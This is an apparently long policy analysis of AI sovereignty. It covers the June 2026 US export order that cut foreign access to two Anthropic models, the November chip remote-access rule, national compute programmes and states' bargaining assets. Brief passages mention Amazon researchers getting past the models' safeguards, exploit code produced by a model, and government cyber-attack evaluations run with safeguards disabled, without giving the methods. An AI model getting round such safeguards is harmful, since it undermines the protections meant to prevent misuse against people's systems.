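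Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round those safeguards. The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's, which is that a tester had found a narrow technique exposing a few minor vulnerabilities. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, mentions a reported ninety-minute ultimatum in *The Anthropic episode*.

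The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, but did not explain the security concern in detail. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running. Customers who used the two models through cloud companies lost access at the same time, because the order bound the developer.

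In its first statement, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique for getting Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. By 30 June Anthropic had conceded that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The company added that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things.

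Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and the organisations that regained access were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that OpenAI said the same day that it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners approved by the government. OpenAI was complying with a request rather than an order.

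Lutnick ended the controls in his third letter, dated 30 June. A licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about new ways round its safeguards, and computing power for government research.

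All of these promises were to Washington. On 30 June American organisations already had Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to its foreign partners. As in the censorship of 1899, people with no part in the quarrel lost a service they depended on, but this time users in the controlling country lost it too, at least for the first two weeks.

### Is answering a question an export?

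The US government had applied export controls to AI chips for years and had tried to apply them to model weights. In June 2026, it used them for the first time to restrict access to a model that never left the developer's servers.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* treats the tool as familiar but the order's scope, every foreign national in the world, as unprecedented.

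The order's scope did not fit its legal grounds well. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the order also covered a Canadian accountant. He also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The harder question was whether anything had been exported at all. When an engineer in the United States hands controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the technology has to be released, and that in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, decided that merely potential access does not count. People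 using Fable 5 get answers to their questions without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. The cloud industry had also relied on three BIS opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. As Mayer Brown summarises them, using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

Commerce could have argued that a model's answers can reveal its capabilities to rivals. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But export law's treatment of a similar case weakens this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, yet showing a foreigner the finished program in the United States does not count as an export.

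Rozenshtein suggests a better argument. Export law defines technology broadly as information needed to develop or use controlled goods, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled. This would justify banning such answers, but it would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not block them, and whether they could was in dispute.

Members of Congress seem to have doubted that BIS had this power. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links the bill to what many saw as a gap in the bureau's authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that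 Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, but the legal question remained unsettled.

These doubts gave foreign users no protection. The British and French cable companies could read the American order of 1898 narrowly because much of their business lay outside American territory. Anthropic is an American company, had a Friday evening to decide, and could not tell foreign users from American ones. It publicly disagreed but complied. A court might eventually have found the order to Anthropic unlawful, but a hospital or bank in Europe would have been without the model in the meantime.

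### The November rule on rented chips

The United States next restricted access to computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) described the rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

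The first part of the rule covers data centres worldwide that serve companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to such a centre if it knows the centre will give these customers more than a set amount of computing power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case decisions and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

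The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold. Woodward and Rogoyski describe clusters of 100,000 chips as the normal unit for frontier work in 2026, so the rule also covers operations far too small to train a leading model. BIS intends this, since its stated concern is both training and running advanced models.

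The rule tries to block several ways round the limit. It counts centres that share work over a network as one centre. A centre whose chips arrived legally needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Centres already doing so had until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

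The November rule has a stronger legal basis than the June letter because it licenses chips, which are goods, rather than the answers a computer sends back. But like the letter, it stretches the idea of a transfer, since a data centre in Malaysia can come under the rule by signing a new customer even if no chip moves.

The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The government of Brazil would need Washington's approval to equip its own computing centre, while an American cloud company could install the same chips in São Paulo and only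 report them. This is a reasonable way to stop smuggling if American companies are better at checking their customers. It also gives governments in the five countries a reason to rent computing power from American firms instead of building their own centres.

BIS also says that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. A state could therefore be penalised for what private data-centre operators on its soil do.

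Finally, the rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into three tiers, with easy access to American chips for eighteen close allies, almost none for countries under arms embargoes, and a capped amount for everyone else. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added the first control on the weights of advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule and never enforced it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

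Since the repeal, the United States has had no standing control written specifically for model weights, even though they are the part of an AI model that fits export law best, because they can be copied and sent abroad. The government did cut off access to a running model, which fits export law worst. Chip policy has also moved in both directions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China easier by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Ten months later, BIS made renting chips harder. A foreign government planning a data centre with a ten-year life has to allow for several such reversals.

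### China and open weights

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so once users have downloaded a model such as Kimi K3, China has much less power to cut off their access than the United States had with Fable 5. China has more power over later models, because it can block their release.

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published draft Announcement No. 48, which would set thresholds for model weights, require registration and apply to online services. Its effect on foreign users would depend mostly on where the thresholds fall. If they cover the models that Chinese companies now give away, countries that rely on a steady supply of free Chinese models would lose access to the newest ones. Woodward and Rogoyski had already warned that Beijing might change its mind about open releases, for example if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

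Washington could also make Chinese models harder to get. In July 2026, after reports that the American government was considering limits on them, a group writing on behalf of 179 founders and member companies asked officials to base safeguards on a model's capabilities and uses, not on whether its weights were public. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite about Chinese open models to policymakers that same week. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they have a commercial reason to worry about free ones as well as a safety argument.

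An American ban on Chinese model weights could remove them from American websites and cloud services, where many foreign users download or run them. A state that relies on those weights in case Washington cuts off its access to American models would then need its own copy and its own computers to run them.

### A deliberate switch or a clumsy reaction?

European politicians reacted within hours of Anthropic's announcement, and many saw it as proof that Washington could turn off Europe's technology whenever it chose. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella on the far right and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left both treated it as a matter of French sovereignty. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight. The European Commission's first response was milder,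 saying that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting a model that had been "switched off by a foreign government". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* discusses his remark alongside the Commission's plans, put forward earlier in June, to strengthen European chips, cloud services and AI. The order therefore reinforced an existing policy.

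Christakis, who had criticised the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by threat, argues that the "kill switch" reading is wrong. By his account of the press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everybody, Americans included. When they moved to compel the company, no law let them order it at short notice to stop serving American customers. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad, and no agency can recall AI software the way regulators can recall a medicine. Export control was the strongest tool available, and it distinguishes foreigners from Americans. In the 1990s the same kind of law restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it.

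Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the government's interests. He calls the order a knee-jerk response and argues that a White House wanting to coerce its allies could do so in less self-destructive ways than making the country's most profitable companies turn away customers.

Both arguments are persuasive about 12 June but weaker about what followed. Christakis stresses that Americans lost access to the models too, but from 26 June selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 while foreign partners waited. Officials may have started with the organisations they knew best, but Americans still got access first. The European Union later asked for guarantees of future access and did not get them.

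Some observers suspected that the target was Anthropic itself. The company had quarrelled with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. CEPA, a Washington think tank, stresses that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before launch and then shut it down within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is only partial evidence against this theory, because OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order like Anthropic's.

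The evidence so far suggests that Washington was most likely reacting hastily to a security report, and the feud may have made its response harsher. Nobody has produced evidence that it demanded anything from a foreign government in return for restoring access to the models, and coercion requires a demand. But the absence of intent to coerce reassures dependent states less than Christakis and Reiners suggest, because even an accidental worldwide cutoff shows everyone, including US officials, that the method works.

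The most direct evidence for deciding between the two views would be what officials wrote before the letter went out. Messages showing that they asked for a worldwide withdrawal and discussed how to spare allies would support the clumsy-reaction view, while messages about the effect on European bargaining positions would support the other. If Legion LegalTech's suit forced the government to produce its reasoning, some of this evidence might become public.

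The conditions for restoring access also help show the motive for a cutoff. In June they concerned filters, testing and information about threats, as expected if the motive was security. If a future restoration depended on a country's tariffs, purchases or dealings with China, that would be strong evidence of another motive. A cutoff that followed a trade dispute, with no new security finding, would also suggest another motive, whereas one that followed a report by Amazon's researchers would not.

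Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has no standard process for judging the risks of unsafe models and no proportionate remedies. As long as that is true, officials can say that the law forced them to draw a line between Americans and foreigners. The best test of that explanation would come if Congress created a proper way to halt an unsafe model for all users. If officials still chose to shut out only foreigners, they could no longer say the law required it.

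## What do national computing centres and national AI models secure?

A European government with its own data centre would still have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because the American order applied to Anthropic. What a national centre secures depends on where it is, who owns it, who operates it, who designed its chips, and which governments can give orders to the companies involved. Officials tend to treat these as one question in their speeches.

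*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a catalogue from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), includes Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud". The machines are in Abu Dhabi, and a government department there owns the project. But Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud service on more than 4,000 chips from Nvidia, also an American company. The location helps to keep government data inside the emirate, but Oracle remains under American jurisdiction.

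### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

A state can claim authority over a data centre because the centre is on its territory or because one of its companies runs it. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how often a foreign operator exposes a data centre to the second kind of claim.

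In mid-2024, researchers asked an AI search tool, Perplexity, the same question about sovereign computing projects for each of 193 countries, and checked its results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services from it. Few projects publish their number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

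| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a modest number of these centres, including the expensive ones. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed processors, regardless of who operated it.

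The share of investment with unidentified operators is large enough that, if all of them were domestic, domestic firms would hold 47 per cent, about the same as American firms. The search question also asked about partnerships with large companies, which probably favoured well-publicised deals with American cloud firms. I therefore put little weight on the paper's figure that American jurisdiction might extend to 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. It adds the 54 per cent of capacity in the United States to 48 per cent of the rest, but the 48 per cent is a share of investment, some of it not yet spent, rather than of capacity.

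### The Sovereign AI Index

The *Sovereign AI Index* (CNAS, 2026) counts only projects with government backing, and leaves out the United States and China. A project needs a documented government commitment, a stated national interest and real public support. Where a budget is public, the government must have put in at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Computing projects must be in the country or region they serve. Buying a commercial AI service does not count.

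In April 2026 about 70 per cent of the tracked projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one. In the August update, which covers 184 projects in 67 countries, the share with a foreign partner has fallen to about 63 per cent, but four-fifths of those still have an American one. Roughly half the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner, which looks like a move towards independence.

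This move is smaller than it looks, because a project can depend on a foreign company without listing it as a partner. CNAS names only Korean partners for A.X K1, South Korea's largest tracked model, although its developer trained it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of all the infrastructure projects in the index. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta.

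### What five programmes have delivered

The European Union has the largest plan of the five programmes here, but the newest part of that plan has produced the least so far. The EU already has 12 public supercomputers and is setting up 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies computing time and support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". The European Commission expects each to need at least €4–5 billion, mostly from private investors.

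The EU's own contribution is a promise to buy computing time. It would spend up to €500 million on each of four smaller projects and €1 billion on each of three larger ones, with member states matching the money, according to the EU website Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Only €1 billion of this €5 billion comes from the current EU budget. The other €4 billion depends on a budget that the EU has not yet adopted, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026).

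In October Brussels moved the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. On 5 November it postponed the smaller projects again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could settle their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives both dates). Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a Nordic-Baltic bid in mid-November, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Selected centres have 18 months from signature to open, so the earliest would probably start work in the second half of 2028.

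Two details of the tender weaken its claim to sovereignty. Large foreign cloud companies may become the main early customers, and their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". The Commission has also signed letters of intent to secure chips from AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. The letters may help with a shortage, but none of the companies can promise an American export licence.

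European models have received far less money. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions and companies, has €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*, which is less than one per cent of the cost of a single gigafactory. In March 2026 the group's *First year progress and next steps* still described first steps towards its models. A separate project, which includes the University of Edinburgh, has released EuroLLM-22B, an open model with 22 billion parameters. In July 2026 the Commission's translation department published an open model for all 24 official languages, which it built on Mixtral, an existing open model, according to the language-industry site Slator.

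Switzerland trained its open model, Apertus, from scratch. Apertus performs below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The canton gave up general ability it did not need and kept control of its documents.

South Korea has gone further with a single model. A group led by SK Telecom released A.X K1 in December 2025, with grants from the science ministry. The model has 519 billion parameters, and anyone may download it and use it commercially. SK Telecom bought the Nvidia H200 chips itself, starting with 1,024 and increasing to 1,536, and the main training run took about 73 days. This was a serious engineering effort, but it used only about one sixty-fifth of the 100,000 chips that Woodward and Rogoyski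 treat as normal for frontier work.

Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have publicly disclosed. CNAS's totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so Japan's rank is better evidence of ambition than of working chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's approach as selective. It funds some domestic models and computing as a fallback, and otherwise stays within global supply chains.

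The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.14 billion, according to Singh and Sengupta. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian models and approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised chip time for 237 projects (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). Korea's A.X K1 used at most 2.7 million chip-hours in its main run, so India's whole allocation would cover three or four runs of that size. A cluster of 100,000 chips would use it up in less than four days.

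The programme has still produced models. The company Sarvam has built two, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, and others work on speech and Indian languages (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). On 26 November the government launched another family, Chariot-1 (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). The state may take a 1 to 2 per cent stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing (Free Press Journal, *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*).

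Sarvam has since announced that it will also run other developers' open-weight models for customers, including Chinese ones. Critics asked why a company with public support should build a business on foreign models. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame the government for backing selected companies without building an industry around them. The announcement is still good news for continuity, because an Indian company that can run any open model on machines in India is useful in a cutoff, wherever the model came from.

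### One ministry, three arrangements

Suppose a ministry uses an AI model to search files, draft letters and check software. It could send its queries to a foreign developer's servers abroad. It could use the same closed model in a domestic data centre run by a foreign cloud company. Or it could download an open-weight model and have its own staff run it on its own machines.

Suppose that one of three things happens and lasts four years. Under an access ban, the developer's government forbids the developer to serve foreigners, as in June 2026. Under a chip embargo, the ministry's country cannot buy new advanced chips. Under a legal order to the operator, the government where the operator has its headquarters requires it to stop serving this ministry. For the remote service, assume that the developer is also the operator.

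| Event | Arrangement | After a day | After a year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access ban | Remote service | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Access ban | Foreign-operated centre at home | The building and chips, without the model | An open-weight replacement, if the operator will host one | The same |
| Access ban | Own machines | Everything | The same model, a year older | The same model, or a newer open one |
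| Chip embargo | Remote service | Everything | Everything, with newer models | Everything, with newer models |
| Chip embargo | Foreign-operated centre at home | Everything | Everything, but no room to grow | A shrinking service as chips fail |
| Chip embargo | Own machines | Everything | Everything, but no room to grow | A shrinking service as chips fail |
| Order to the operator | Remote service | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
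| Order to the operator | Foreign-operated centre at home | Nothing | What the state can restart itself, if it owns the chips | The same |
| Order to the operator | Own machines | Everything | Everything | Everything |

A foreign-operated centre at home adds little to continuity. It is still exposed to the access ban, the embargo and the order to its operator, and it does better than the remote service only if someone can replace the lost model or operator. The Dutch had a similar problem when they helped pay for the German-Dutch company's cables, because Germany held the island where the cables met. A centre at home does offer better protection under domestic law and keep data nearby. But its operator may also be ordered to hand over the ministry's queries, and the service would continue with no visible sign of this.

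Owning the machines protects a country against the two sudden events, but gives weak protection against the slow one, an embargo. A remote service does the reverse, because an embargo on a ministry's own country doesn't affect the chips it uses elsewhere. This is a good reason to have both. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight model at home. They also want governments to practise switching between them. Practice matters because organisations lost access to the models in June without notice, in the middle of their work.

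They estimate that a national facility to run such models for government and critical services would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Most states could afford that. Building a cluster to train frontier models costs billions, and the cluster starts becoming outdated immediately.

### How fast a fixed cluster falls behind

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. Growth may now be slowing as electricity, capital and data run short, so it is worth projecting future costs at both rates.

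If training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, a frontier run will need about 43 times as much compute after three years (3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5). A cluster that could train a frontier model in three months when it opened, and was never enlarged, would then need almost eleven years to do the computation for a new one.

That overstates how far its models fall behind, because training methods improve too. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, after three years the unchanged cluster can do what would have taken about 23 times its computing power when it opened.

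Frontier developers get the same gain on top of their growing budgets, so their effective computing power rises about tenfold a year (3.5 × 2.8). At that rate, they would have passed the 23-fold mark about 16 months after the cluster opened. In its third year, the cluster could train the equivalent of a frontier model then about 20 months old.

| Years after opening | Cost of a frontier run, growing 2.4 times a year | Cost of a frontier run, growing 3.5 times a year | Age of the newest frontier model the cluster could match (3.5 times a year) |
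|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| 2 | 6 times | 12 times | 13 months |
| 3 | 14 times | 43 times | 20 months |
| 4 | 33 times | 150 times | 26 months |

At the slower rate, the lag after four years is about 22 months instead of 26. Both figures understate the lag. Chips become better value each year, so the frontier's lead in computing is larger than its lead in spending. The calculation also assumes that the cluster's engineers learn every improvement as soon as the leading companies do, but those companies keep many of their methods secret. Hardly any national clusters are at the frontier even when they open.

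Still, a fixed cluster falls roughly half a year further behind the frontier each year, but it remains useful. A government that needs only a competent model can accept that lag, while one that wants to negotiate as the owner of a rival frontier model has to keep spending.

### Open weights as a fallback

Most governments can download a model instead of training one. The best measured comparison with closed models comes from Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model of July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested its ability to attack computer systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 typically reached step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test with 41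 recent software flaws, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20, and Kimi K3 on none.

The gap was large on the hardest work, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got that performance. Attacking networks is also an unusually demanding test. Woodward and Rogoyski note that sorting security alerts, deciding which software to update first and reviewing code do not require a frontier model. A ministry using a model to draft letters would probably notice the difference even less.

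A model whose weights a state has already downloaded keeps working as well as it did at first, and the staff already know its faults. But its knowledge of the world goes out of date, and it becomes relatively worse for cyber defence as attackers obtain better models. It may also contain weaknesses that its developer will never fix.

A model's weights are useless without machines to run them. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2.8 terabytes, so just holding them takes 20 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, such as Korea's H200s. Moonshot, the developer, recommends at least 64 chips. Most users therefore reach even open models of this size through a cloud company, and a government can cut off that access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights and own enough computing power to run them.

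Both producer states are now putting pressure on this fallback. China's draft Announcement No. 48 could limit which new models its companies release, and in July 2026 the American government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state's main supplier and its fallback could then both be subject to the same foreign government.

American limits would not switch off a model that already runs on a foreign ministry's own machines. The startup founders who wrote to Washington that month accepted stricter rules for AI services that a company under a rival government controls or operates, but not for published weights that users run locally. This distinction is sensible because nobody abroad can stop an offline copy or read its queries. The copy still contains whatever its developer trained into it, so a state should test it before relying on it.

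Governments worried about China can start from American or French open models instead, and most do. But CNAS found that Chinese models, which were largely absent from national projects before 2025, now appear in projects in six countries.

### The case for training a national model anyway

CNAS reports that the models governments have trained from scratch all lag far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. If open models are better and free, a national one can look like an expensive national symbol. Yet the number of from-scratch projects has roughly doubled every year, and they now make up about 40 per cent of national model projects.

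Language, the usual justification for building a national AI model, is not sufficient on its own. Large developers do neglect small languages, but a government can continue training an open model on local texts. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost in single-digit millions of dollars, and the Commission's translators did much the same with Mixtral. A government doesn't need to build its own model for confidentiality either, since a downloaded one keeps documents just as private.

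Skills are a stronger reason. A state that relies on downloaded models needs people who can judge whether a model is safe, adapt it, repair its faults and run it on whatever chips are available. Engineers can learn some of this by evaluating models, but they learn much more by training a large one themselves, including what developers do not publish. These skills make the 20-month lag above achievable. Without a team that has them, the same chips would produce a much worse model, and only others would benefit from the fall in training costs.

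Training its own models also protects a country if the supply of open models ends. A country that only adapts other developers' models depends on a few companies and two governments, which decide whether good ones keep being released. Germany lost its Atlantic cables within hours in 1914, but it still had the cable factory at Nordenham, which made the new line twelve years later. Similarly, if the releases stopped, a country that had recently trained a decent model would be behind but could keep training its own.

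This argument supports a more modest programme than most official plans. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many sovereign AI efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise. A large cluster without experienced staff would do little to fix the lack of expertise. Korea's training run used about 1,500 chips for less than three months. A government that paid for a run of that size every year, published the results and kept the team together would get most of the benefit. It would still need foreign chips, and its programme would not force American or Chinese developers to change their terms.

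## What can states without frontier AI developers bargain with?

To get better terms from American developers or the US government, a state needs something they want. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, South Korea and Taiwan have chip and memory factories, the Gulf states have energy and money, and the European Union and India have huge numbers of users. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country can own the whole AI supply chain, and recommends "managed interdependence", which means mapping each dependency and spreading it across several partners.

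An asset helps in bargaining only if someone has the legal power to withhold it and can withstand the consequences of doing so. What a state can obtain also depends on whom it bargains with. Anthropic or OpenAI can change prices, contracts and privacy settings, but only the US government can promise not to repeat the order of June 2026.

### Dutch lithography machines

Tanner and colleagues rank EU member states among the leaders in every layer of AI except computing hardware. Yet ASML's chipmaking machines, which are part of that hardware layer, are Europe's strongest bargaining asset. ASML's engineers must constantly maintain the machines, so refusing to service them would hurt chipmakers sooner than refusing to sell new ones.

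The Dutch government has the legal power to block ASML's exports, which it licenses under an EU regulation on goods with both civil and military uses and under additional rules of its own. To use that power against the United States, it would have to refuse machines or servicing to Intel and Micron, or to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. ASML would lose some of its best customers. The US government could also retaliate quickly, because ASML's light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego.

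The Dutch government's control over ASML's exports has so far mostly served American policy. The government has kept ASML's most advanced machines from China, and in 2023 it restricted some older models under American pressure, although China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

Europe's position won it some concessions in June 2026, when the United States wanted it to join Pax Silica, a group Washington had launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals among friendly countries. France had called the project colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's equipment. The EU's formal terms for joining also left its export controls and foreign investment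 screening untouched, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join*.

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in the same week. *Netherlands to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite ASML dispute* (Sterling, 2026) calls this an important win for American technology diplomacy. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington at the time to lobby against the Match Act, a bill that would force allies to align with American export controls on China.

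Lithography therefore probably changed what Washington asked for. But the assurance only let Europe keep a freedom it already had. Officials gave it without putting it in any published text, and Congress could override it by passing the Match Act.

### Korean memory and Taiwanese factories

South Korea and Taiwan both license exports of strategic technology, so either government could legally hold back the parts that American AI companies need most. Taiwan has tried this on a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days.

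Using the same power against the United States would do South Korea and Taiwan far more harm. Nvidia is a vital customer of SK Hynix and TSMC, and both governments depend on American military support. Washington also controls equipment that the Korean firms need. In August 2025 it withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, and later replaced it with one-year permits.

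Korea has still done well without threatening anyone. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK for memory, and in the same announcement agreed to explore building data centres in Korea. Later that month Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. It's hard to call this leverage, because Nvidia wants to sell chips and OpenAI was looking for data-centre sites in many countries. But a company that needs scarce memory has good reason to keep its supplier's home country happy, though the Korean government cannot turn that goodwill into a promise from Washington.

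Taiwan has made a more explicit trade. In January 2026 the United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. In return, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in America, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. TSMC's importance helped Taiwan get those terms, but each factory that opens in Arizona gives America more chips made outside Taiwan and so reduces what Taiwan could withhold later. Taiwan limits this loss by requiring TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing processes at home for a time.

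### The Gulf bargains

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have made the most extensive bargains so far. They offered land, electricity, quick permits and a great deal of money, all of which their governments or ruling families control directly. Neither country makes a component that AI companies cannot buy elsewhere.

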